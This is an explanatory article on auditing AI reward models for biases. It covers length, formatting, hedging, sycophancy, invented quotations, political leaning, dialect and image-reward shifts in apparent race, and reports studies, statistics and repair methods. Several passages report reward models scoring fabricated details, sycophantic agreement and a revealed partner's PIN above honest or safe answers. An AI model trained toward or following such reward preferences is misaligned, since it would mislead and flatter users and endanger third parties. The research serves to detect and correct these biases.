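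Suppose an auditor pads eight answers with repetition and the scores change by +0.6, +0.2, −0.1, +0.9, +0.4, −0.3, +0.5 and +0.2. The bias strength is the average change, +0.3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.3 gives the padded version a 57% chance of being preferred, compared with 50% if the scores were equal. But the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.62, so the auditor cannot rule out that padding has no effect. With 400 pairs and the same average and spread, the interval would narrow to 0.26 to 0.34.

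Many studies instead report a preference rate, the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher. A neutral reward model has a rate of about 50%. For a rate p measured on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest at p = 0.5. At that rate, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 pairs. With 200 pairs the margin is 7 points, and with 100 it is 10. The pairs should come from different prompts, because twenty rewrites of one answer carry much less information than twenty separate answers.

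An auditor should report both the preference rate and the score gap, because they can give different impressions. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which the question is why leaves change colour in autumn. FsfairX, a public reward model from 2024, scores a long, well-formatted answer that invents an "autumn hormone" at −3.0312 and a short, correct answer at −3.0468. A preference rate counts this as a full win for the wrong answer, but the gap of 0.016 corresponds to a probability of only 50.4% that the wrong answer is preferred.

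Reward models score answers on different scales, so the raw sizes of their biases can't be compared directly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 was 2.8 points for a reward model from the Allen Institute and 10.7 for one from Skywork. A length effect of one point would be large in the Allen Institute's model and modest in Skywork's. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of that model's scores makes the effects comparable.

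### Correlations and imperfect rewrites

Checking whether longer answers score higher in an existing set is easier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because longer answers may also be more complete or more accurate. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *RATE* that such a comparison can show a large effect for a feature that doesn't affect the reward model's scores at all.

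Pooling answers to different prompts can also mislead. Scores are comparable only within a prompt, so some of a pooled correlation may come from arbitrary differences between prompts. For example, the Allen Institute's reward model's scores rise with length across all the answers in RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.37. But among answers to the same prompt, Fein and colleagues found correlations close to zero (−0.06 on general requests and +0.03 on mathematics). In their controlled test, the same reward model penalised verbose answers more heavily than any other they examined.

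Controlled tests also have a weakness, because changing one feature often changes others. An auditor can remove bold type without changing any words, but changing length or tone usually requires rewriting the text. The language models that do the rewriting tend to clean up other parts of the text as well.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos to 30% of the words in reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. When they asked GPT-4o to make one of the altered reviews start with a consonant and change nothing else, it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

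Their remedy is to rewrite each review twice. GPT-4o turns the first rewrite back into a version that starts with a vowel, and the auditor compares the two rewrites instead of comparing one with the original. Both rewrites have correct spelling and score −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be. Across all the reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the other estimates drifted further from the truth. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

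Double rewriting gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the score. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, because lengthening an answer can introduce new claims and shortening it can remove a necessary step. The auditor therefore has to read a sample of the rewrites, though some checks can be automated. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, discards a rewrite if it shares too few words with the original or, in some subject areas, if it fails to preserve the numbers.

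Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to several leading reward models of 2024 and found a much smaller effect of length than the simple comparison had shown. They suggest that much of the apparent length bias may come from poor measurement. They also examined OffsetBias, which NCSOFT made by retraining FsfairX to remove length bias and several other biases. The retraining reduced length bias less than it first appeared to, and it may have introduced a penalty on complex answers.

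### Early findings on length and formatting

Researchers had noticed for years that assistants write longer answers after RLHF, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced this mainly to the reward models. They trained reward models on three datasets of web questions, technical questions and conversations. The labels favoured the longer answer in only 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs, respectively. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The models gave the two answers in most pairs nearly even odds, and their few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, usually favoured the longer answer. They seem to have learned to favour length from a small set of easy pairs.

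Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation on the web questions, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the conversations, it hardly reduced the correlation. In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues trained an assistant on the web questions with a reward based only on length. AI judges preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for an assistant trained with the learned reward model. The judges may also have been biased toward longer answers, and the researchers acknowledge that a longer answer can legitimately be more informative.

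Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extended bias testing to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. For each formatting pattern, they collected 200 answers that contained it, removed the pattern, and recorded how often each judge preferred the original.

| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (AI judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
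| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

With 200 pairs, ArmoRM's rates for lists and emojis are consistent with no preference, but it almost always prefers bold text. ArmoRM labelled most of Skywork's 2024 dataset, so that preference could have entered the data wherever the two answers in a pair differed in formatting. NCSOFT retrained FsfairX to reduce bias, but the resulting model, OffsetBias, favours lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

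Very little data is enough to make a reward model prefer lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing lists from a training set, and the resulting reward model preferred lists in 51% of pairs. After they added pairs favouring lists, which made up 0.7% of the data, the rate rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the rate at which the model preferred bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

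Human votes show style effects too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) re-analysed the votes on Chatbot Arena, the site later called LMArena. The Arena ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. LMSYS, the research group that ran it, added terms for the differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, so that a chatbot no longer got credit for these. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists. When the analysts left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because lists then took credit for the length that usually comes with them. LMSYS itself calls the analysis observational. Explaining a solution step by step, for instance, could make an answer both longer and better. (The Arena's analysts later extended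 the method to emojis and sentiment, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, describe.)

Reward models have since become much less biased by formatting. The RM-Bench benchmark has a hard set of comparisons in which the worse answer has the more polished style. According to figures in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model from 2024 picked the better answer in 49.3% of these comparisons, about the same as guessing. The second-generation model of the same size did so in 86.5%.

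### Biases in recent reward models

That successor, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, is one of the five reward models in the study by Fein and colleagues at Stanford. Two others are Skywork models from the same second-generation training process but with Qwen base models, so comparing the three shows how much the base model matters. The remaining two are the Allen Institute's 8-billion-parameter model and a much older model based on Microsoft's DeBERTa, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023.

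To test length, the researchers had a small Llama model attempt school mathematics problems up to 100 times each. For each problem, they picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The Llama model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The researchers' standard allows length to have some effect, but verbosity should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Each reward model therefore scored the incorrect solution against both the concise and the verbose versions of the correct one.

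| Reward model | Prefers concise correct answer to incorrect one | Prefers verbose correct answer to incorrect one | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

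The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long, and its 83.7% comes almost entirely from a preference for length. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues attribute this to over-correction, since the developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, but the study doesn't test that explanation by retraining. Part of the penalty could also be justified, because each verbose solution is a single rewrite by a small language model, which may have added clumsy or mistaken steps. Even so, an auditor who looked only for a preference for long answers would have cleared all four models.

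*Hedging.* The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They argue that a correct answer, hedged or not, should score higher than an incorrect one, and that a wrong answer should score higher with a hedge than without. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On mathematics, the Skywork Llama model scored the hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the reward models mostly scored the unhedged one higher. The Allen Institute's model was an exception on one question set, where it scored the hedged answer higher 63% of the time. This bias may come partly from the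 preference labels, since answers expressing uncertainty also lose more often in Anthropic's preference data.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a suggestion to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is 12". They kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, so that agreement with a wrong suggestion would not simply reflect an inability to pick the right answer. The Skywork Qwen 8B model favored the wrong suggestion 24% of the time, the Skywork Llama model 31%, the Allen Institute's model 58% and DeBERTa 63%. When the suggestion was correct, DeBERTa favored it only 60% of the time, although it had picked the same answers without a suggestion.

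The order of the options inside a question can bias a reward model, even though the model scores one answer at a time and so cannot be affected by the order of two competing answers. Fein and colleagues listed four possible answers in the prompt and moved the correct one from first place to last. On mathematics, accuracy changed by 4 to 37 points, depending on the reward model. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, and the newer models generally did better when it came first. The bias also varied a lot by subject. The Skywork Llama model's accuracy changed by 24 points on mathematics but did not change on a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

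*Model-specific style.* Language models have recognisable habits of phrasing, and a reward model may favour some of them. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models, calculated how probable each answer was under each of ten language models relative to the other nine, and correlated these relative probabilities with the reward scores. The correlations average only about 0.1 in size, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. They conclude that model-specific style contaminates the scores. The evidence is weaker than for the other biases because the test is a correlation, not a controlled comparison, and text that resembles Qwen2.5's may simply be better on average.

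*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), another benchmark, finds that length still affects the second-generation Skywork models, with bias-susceptibility rates of 12.5% for the Qwen 8B model and 15.5% for the Llama one.

### Repair by removing a direction

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. Inside a reward model, the text becomes a long list of numbers, the internal representation, and a final step combines these into one score. The repair needs examples with and without the unwanted feature. The auditor averages the representations of the verbose answers, subtracts the average for the concise ones, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. For any new answer with representation h, the repaired representation is

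h′ = h − (p · h) p

which is h with its component along p removed. This operation is called projection.

If a representation has two numbers, a verbose answer might be (3, 2) and a concise one (1, 2). The final step multiplies the first number by −0.4 and the second by 1, then adds the results, so the verbose answer scores 0.8 and the concise one 1.6. The representations differ only in the first number, so p is (1, 0). After projection, both become (0, 2) and score 2.0.

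The repair worked well on length and hedging. The Allen Institute's model now preferred the verbose correct solution to the incorrect one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, while its accuracy on concise solutions stayed about the same. DeBERTa's rate fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which removed the bias but left the model still unable to judge mathematics. The Skywork Llama model improved by only two points. The average accuracy lost to hedging fell from 22.6 points to almost zero. On average, the repaired models still sensibly preferred direct answers on questions they got right, and tended to prefer hedged ones on questions they got wrong. Position bias fell clearly in some models and hardly at all in others.

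The length repair reduced general ability only slightly. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, though the Allen Institute's model lost 1.9 points. In their statistical test, the researchers checked only whether the loss was under 5 points, a generous margin given that the top five reward models on that benchmark were only about 5 points apart.

The practical benefits were also modest. In one test, each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. The repair raised the average share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa. For general requests, the researchers had to derive a new length direction from similar prompts. After adjusting for length, an AI judge preferred the repaired version's picks for four of the five reward models. The exception was the Allen Institute's model. The repair brought its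 correlation between length and score closer to zero, but the judge preferred its new picks only 46% of the time, apparently because the repair had also removed something useful.

This method did not fix sycophancy. On mathematics questions, it raised the rate at which the Allen Institute's model gave in to a wrong suggestion from 76% to 89%, and lowered the rate at which a correct suggestion corrected a wrong verdict from 96% to 28%. The models' internal representations help explain why. A simple classifier could separate verbose from concise answers almost perfectly in the four newer models, but it was much worse at separating agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. If one direction represents both kinds of agreement, removing it removes both. Fein and colleagues expect a single correction to fail for model-specific style too, because style is mixed up with content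 in ways that depend on the prompt.

Cruder repairs can replace one error with another. Shinoda and colleagues tested a published method that estimates how much of each score is due to length and subtracts it. On the hard part of RM-Bench, the method raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50% to 80%. On the easy part, where the better answer is also more polished, accuracy fell from 88% to 60%, and overall accuracy did not change. Their own method, which freezes the neurons most closely associated with five style features (fewer than 2% of all neurons), avoided this trade-off but changed the results very little. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines repairs that move a bias elsewhere. An auditor of a repaired reward model should therefore rerun every test, including those for biases the developer did not try to fix.

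### Comparing reward models with people

All of these tests compare a reward model with a norm that the auditor has chosen. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used human judgments as the norm. It tested four reward models trained on Skywork's 80,000-pair dataset for bias toward five features: length, structure such as lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, it took 100 questions and used double rewriting to create two answers to each, one with more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

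The paper reports skew, the preference rate for the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority disagree. An auditor needs both, because a reward model could prefer longer answers as often as people do, but on different pairs.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the rates were 47.5% and 20.9%, and the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49%, so the reward models predicted people's choices on jargon no better than chance. Disagreement also exceeded 50% on vagueness, where reward models often favoured answers that touched on many topics without explaining any. The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs,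 but people usually preferred it too, and the two disagreed on only about 13%. On sycophancy, the reward models preferred agreeable answers slightly less often than people did. Three commercial language models acting as judges preferred them in roughly 75–85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

These reward models favoured longer responses, whereas Skywork's second generation penalises verbosity in the Stanford test. The two results do not conflict, because the training data and the tests differ, but they show that a finding about one version of a reward model may not hold for the next.

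With 100 pairs per feature, each preference rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The difference on length is still clear, but the individual human verdicts are unreliable. In the paper's agreement score, a unanimous vote counts as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so the 71.9% average for length implies that all three people agreed on only about one pair in six. The judges for vagueness were unanimous on more than half the pairs, but they were the researchers themselves.

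Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in the data.

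Imbalance in the training labels explains the reward models' preference for structure better than it explains their other preferences. Length and vagueness were related to the training labels about as weakly as they were to people's choices in the test, so the labels cannot easily account for the models' preference for them. The base model, or other features that accompany length, could be responsible. The paper describes the training labels as human preferences, although ArmoRM assigned most of them, so the preference for structure may come partly from ArmoRM.

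To reduce these biases, the researchers retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 additional pairs per feature, in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. On length, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from −17.8 to +11.0. Disagreement rose slightly on structure and sycophancy. The reward models had not favoured those features more than people did before retraining, so the training pushed them too far against those features.

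### Taste or bias?

A developer might argue that a reward model should favor lists and thorough answers because people like them. The human comparison largely supports this argument for structure. A neutral 50% is the wrong standard for judging the model's 89.5% preference rate if people prefer the structured version just as often. The comparison counts against the argument for length, because people in the study usually preferred the shorter version.

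Agreement with human judges does not always show that a reward model is unbiased, because style can mislead people too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowdworkers, experts and language models. The judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Questions with known answers help because their correctness does not depend on taste. People may reasonably disagree about how long a solution should be, but a reward model should not score a wrong solution above a correct one just because the correct one is long or hedged.

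*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on Arena votes in which style favoured one answer and people chose the other. On average, the reward models scored the voters' choice higher in only 33% of these pairs, and the worst did so in 20%. Adjusting each model's final scoring step to rely less on features such as length and confidence raised the average to 51%. Some failures are expected on a test made up entirely of exceptions, but choosing at random would score 50%, so in most of these reward models style was outweighing whatever they had learned about content.

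Whether a preference for lists is reasonable also depends on the prompt. Lists suit a request for packing tips but not a request for a letter of condolence. An auditor can include prompts that ask for a single sentence or for plain prose and check whether the preference disappears. If it persists, the general popularity of lists does not justify it. Even a widely shared taste can be wrong for a particular user, and a reward model that scores a response the same for every user will train an assistant to ignore minorities such as the Community Alignment annotators who preferred paragraphs to lists.

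## Searching for unnamed biases and for favoured values and groups

All the tests described so far check for features that somebody already suspected. Few auditors would think to check whether a reward model favours three spaces between words, but one leading model does on some topics. To find such preferences, an auditor can have a language model propose features to test, or score enough possible answers to reveal unexpected patterns. The same approaches can show which values and social groups a reward model favours, though it is often harder to say what a fair score would be in those cases.

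### Letting a language model propose the features

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search that needs only a reward model's scores. They ran it on Skywork's second-generation Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as workplace emails or questions about made-up events:

1. A language model writes prompts on the topic, six open models of different sizes answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
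2. Another language model reads several answers to one prompt with their scores and lists features that distinguish the high-scoring ones. The researchers do not mention reward models, so that it won't simply recite known biases. They also turn the scores upside down, which makes the high-scoring answers look like the bad ones and encourages it to name undesirable features.
3. For each feature, a rewriting model adds the feature to existing answers and changes as little else as possible, which produces counterfactual pairs. The reward model scores both versions, and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
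4. The search keeps the features that the reward model favours most and the judge favours least. A language model proposes four variations of each, and the search tests these in the same way. After five rounds, it has tried 320 features on the topic.
5. The best survivors face new prompts and three rewriting models from different companies. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything that people would not object to.
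6. The remaining features face a final test on prompts that the search has never used.

The last two steps are necessary because a search this wide will turn up some apparent effects by chance. If none of the 320 features had any effect, about 16 would pass a test at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect) by the number of features tested. The final test covered the 17 remaining features at a 1% threshold, so a feature needed an uncorrected p-value below about 0.0006. The effect also had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, since a single rewriter might tend to add something else along with the feature.

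### What the search found

The 17 candidates came from only seven of the topics. The final test confirmed ten of the candidates, meaning that the reward model favoured the feature and the judge disfavoured it. The table shows five of these, with ranges across the three rewriters.

| Feature added | Topic | Change in score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Opinions on politics | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
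| A short quotation from a named official, with no source | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| A claim to learn continuously from interactions | The model's own consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Help with unethical behaviour | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |

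The search found the preference for triple spaces indirectly. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as a feature. The reward model penalised spelling errors, and doubled words even more, but it gave higher scores when a later variation added extra space between words. None of the original answers had triple spaces, so a search limited to existing text could not have found this preference.

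In a typical rewrite, an answer that says it cannot discuss a newspaper's publication history gains a quoted denial from an invented editor. Such quotations led Wang and colleagues to suspect that the reward model favoured fabrication more generally, so they tested a feature they had written themselves, specific but subtly false details about the fictitious event. Adding these details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time.

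A gap of 2.52 gives the invented version a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. Because 2.52 is an average and the formula is nonlinear, 93% can differ from both the average probability across pairs and the share of pairs in which the invented version scores higher. If the gap were +6 in half the pairs and −1 in the other half, the average gap would be 2.5. The formula would then give probabilities of 99.8% and 27%, which average 63%, and the invented version would score higher in only half the pairs.

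A bias can also depend on the kind of prompt. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, putting an answer into list form changed its score by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the score by 2.30 points. Lists suit instructions, so the second result may reflect a reasonable preference.

Nobody could defend the triple spaces that way, and their effect varies even more, from +2.37 when users want a conspiracy theory affirmed to −3.68 when they want a workplace email. The reward model clearly favours the extra spaces on 11 of the 20 topics and clearly penalises them on seven. The average effect across all 20 is only +0.07, so an auditor who pooled the topics would conclude that spacing hardly matters.

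### The judge as the norm, and what the search misses

This method counts a preference as a bias when Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagrees with it. The researchers expect the choice of judge to matter little, because they consider the confirmed biases clearly undesirable to people. That is convincing for triple spaces and invented quotations, but less so for the advice to see a mental health professional, which some readers would find considerate and others condescending. For the mistakes that get people caught, the verdict depends on the wording. The judge preferred one rewriter's versions 57% of the time, and those of the other two rewriters 21% and 23% of the time.

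More seriously, the search cannot find a flaw that the judge shares with the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial judge models favour sycophantic answers much more than people do, so a search that relies on one would tend to miss this bias in a reward model.

Reward models can also be judged against human labels. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that starts from 50 preference pairs per reward model and generates possible explanations for the scores. It keeps an explanation only if the reward model disagrees with the human choice on the pair being explained, and if adding and removing the feature changes the score as the explanation predicts. Relying on human choices brings back the problem of label noise.

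Wang and colleagues tested whether their search misses real biases by planting some. They altered a reward model's scores to favour section headings, lists or openings such as "Sure", and added random noise. The language model could still name the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the effect. It did worse when nearly all or hardly any of the sampled answers had the feature.

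Each setting had only ten trials, so even an 80% success rate would have a 95% interval from 49% to 94%. The test also covered only the first round of proposals and only easy-to-spot surface features. It is some evidence that the search would find an obvious, widespread bias, but it doesn't show that the 13 topics without findings are free of bias.

Another way to check a search method is to see whether it rediscovers known patterns. *UNMASK* (2026) applies automated discovery to the labelled answers in RewardBench 2 instead of a reward model's scores. Without being told what to look for, it found that length and formatting separate better from worse answers in parts of the benchmark, and that apologetic refusals are almost always labelled as better in the safety part. An auditor would still have to test whether a given reward model relies on these patterns in the labels.

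### Scoring every one-word answer

If answers are short enough, an auditor can try all of them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten leading open reward models score every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that a language model processes as one unit. Reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

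One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violent crimes in the Gemma-based model, and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, and the Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score.

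The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where over 12,000 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models' average rank for it was 6,591. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they answered a slightly different question with pictures beside it. "Black people" is also an odd reply to a question about the single greatest thing, so part of the low rank may reflect the form of the answer. To separate this effect from bias, an auditor should compare terms for different groups.

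Asking the opposite question helps explain a low score. The researchers used an optimisation method to search for the Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens. "Jews" appeared in such answers both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst thing ever. If the model simply rated the group as bad, it should have scored the word highly on the second question. The result is consistent with the model penalising any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training is the cause, because identity terms often appear in unsafe or rejected examples. Anthropic's preference data has a similar imbalance.

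Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word is, the effect remained clear in eight of the ten models on the "worst thing" question, but in only two on the "best thing" question. There is no obvious reason for a reward model to favour common words, but its base model learned to predict them, so the researchers suspected that some of the base model's tendencies had carried over.

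### Values inherited from the base model

The same group tested this suspicion in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They gave the ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a word list from psychology that separates "agency" (individual goals, with words like "success" and "skills") from "communion" (relationships, with words like "love" and "friends").

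On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions the pattern reversed, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just a bias toward certain words. The difference was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. It is also relative, since both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

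To trace the difference to its source, the researchers compared the language models themselves. In the theory of RLHF, training with a reward raises the probability of high-reward answers in a predictable way. It is therefore possible to work backwards from any two language models to the reward that would turn one into the other. If p is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and q is Llama's, this implicit reward is proportional to log q − log p, plus a constant for each prompt. Words that neither model would ever say can produce huge differences, so the researchers weighted each difference by the word's average probability:

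weighted score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

A word whose probability rises from 2% to 40% gets a score of 0.63. A rise from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million is a larger difference in log probability, but its weighted score is almost zero. The researchers tested the measure by training a Gemma model to favour ten words connected with authority. The measure recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

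Applied to a small Gemma and a small Llama model, the measure ranked "Freedom" first among more than 85,000 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size. The pretrained versions of the two small models, before any chat training, also differed on agency and communion.

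Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the two small base models, using identical data and settings. With Skywork's dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed early on, stabilised about a third of the way through training, and never closed. With subsets of a larger collection, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to even out the difference, which is more than either HelpSteer3 or Skywork's first dataset contains.

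More data may not always remove the differences between model families. In an exploratory test, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than the Gemma ones, and training on 100,000 pairs did not bring them into line with either of the other families. Two reward models from another developer still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, that developer's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's language abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

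Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so these results do not show that any reward model is in error. They do undermine a claim that developers often make or imply, that a reward model represents the preferences of the people who labelled its data. Part of what it favours comes from the company that pretrained the base model, and inspecting the preference dataset would not reveal that. It is less certain how far the results for one-word answers apply to longer ones. The earlier study found similar patterns in optimised answers several tokens long, but many of those were ungrammatical strings that no assistant would write.

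### Political leaning

The norm for judging bias is harder to choose when the statements are political. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had three open reward models, including UltraRM, score pairs of left- and right-leaning statements. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

The researchers then tested whether training for truthfulness alone would produce the same result. They took four datasets of true and false statements, removed the explicitly political content they could find, and trained new reward models on the rest. In 11 of 12 cases, the new models also favoured the left-leaning statements. Annotators' political opinions are unlikely to explain this. The base models may already have associated truthful language with left-leaning language, or the datasets may have contained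 subtler political cues. The experiment does not show that the left-leaning statements were more accurate.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies of finished assistants. Most found a left-leaning tendency, but some found right-leaning positions on particular topics, so an auditor should report political scores topic by topic. It also helps to separate factual claims from questions of value. A reward model should score a well-supported claim above an unsupported one regardless of which party favours it, but for two moral positions on taxation, equal treatment is a more reasonable standard.

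### Dialect

A reward model can disadvantage a group, even when the text never mentions that group, by giving lower scores to the way its members write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 examples from the first RewardBench, leaving out programming questions, and translated the prompts and answers into the dialect using rules that its speakers had helped to validate.

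All 17 models were less accurate at picking the better answer when the text was in African American Language rather than mainstream English. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 models. Some of the new mistakes concerned safety. When a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the code. When both the question and the answers were in African American Language, it favoured the answer with the code.

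The researchers also compared the scores of the same answer in both varieties. On the machine-translated text, every model favoured mainstream English, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or transcribed from speech, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no clear preference. The rule-based translation may partly explain the lower scores on the machine-translated text, since speakers rated the naturalness of such text at only about 3 out of 5. But the test on human-written text is also flawed, because the texts were not answers to anything and the researchers had to leave the prompt empty. The evidence that reward models judge less accurately in this dialect is therefore stronger than the evidence that they score it lower.

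Mire and colleagues also found that reward models favour answers in mainstream English even when the user writes in African American Language. Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. Some may welcome replies in their own dialect, while others may find the imitation insulting. The researchers say future work should involve the communities concerned.

### Gender, race and appearance in image reward models

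Image generators also have reward models, which score a picture for how well it matches a prompt or how much people would like it. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, audited several of them in two ways. First, they adjusted the random noise a generator starts from, step by step, to raise the picture's reward. With a neutral reward model, this should improve the picture and leave the person in it recognisable.

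Optimising images with PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between images, raised the share that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men. Optimising with other reward models changed the subject's apparent race. The researchers started with pictures of subjects such as an Asian doctor and a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. 89% of the non-White subjects were classified as White after optimisation with HPS, and 76% after optimisation with ImageReward. When the researchers minimised the reward instead, non-White subjects mostly kept their apparent race, so the optimisation procedure alone does not explain the shift.

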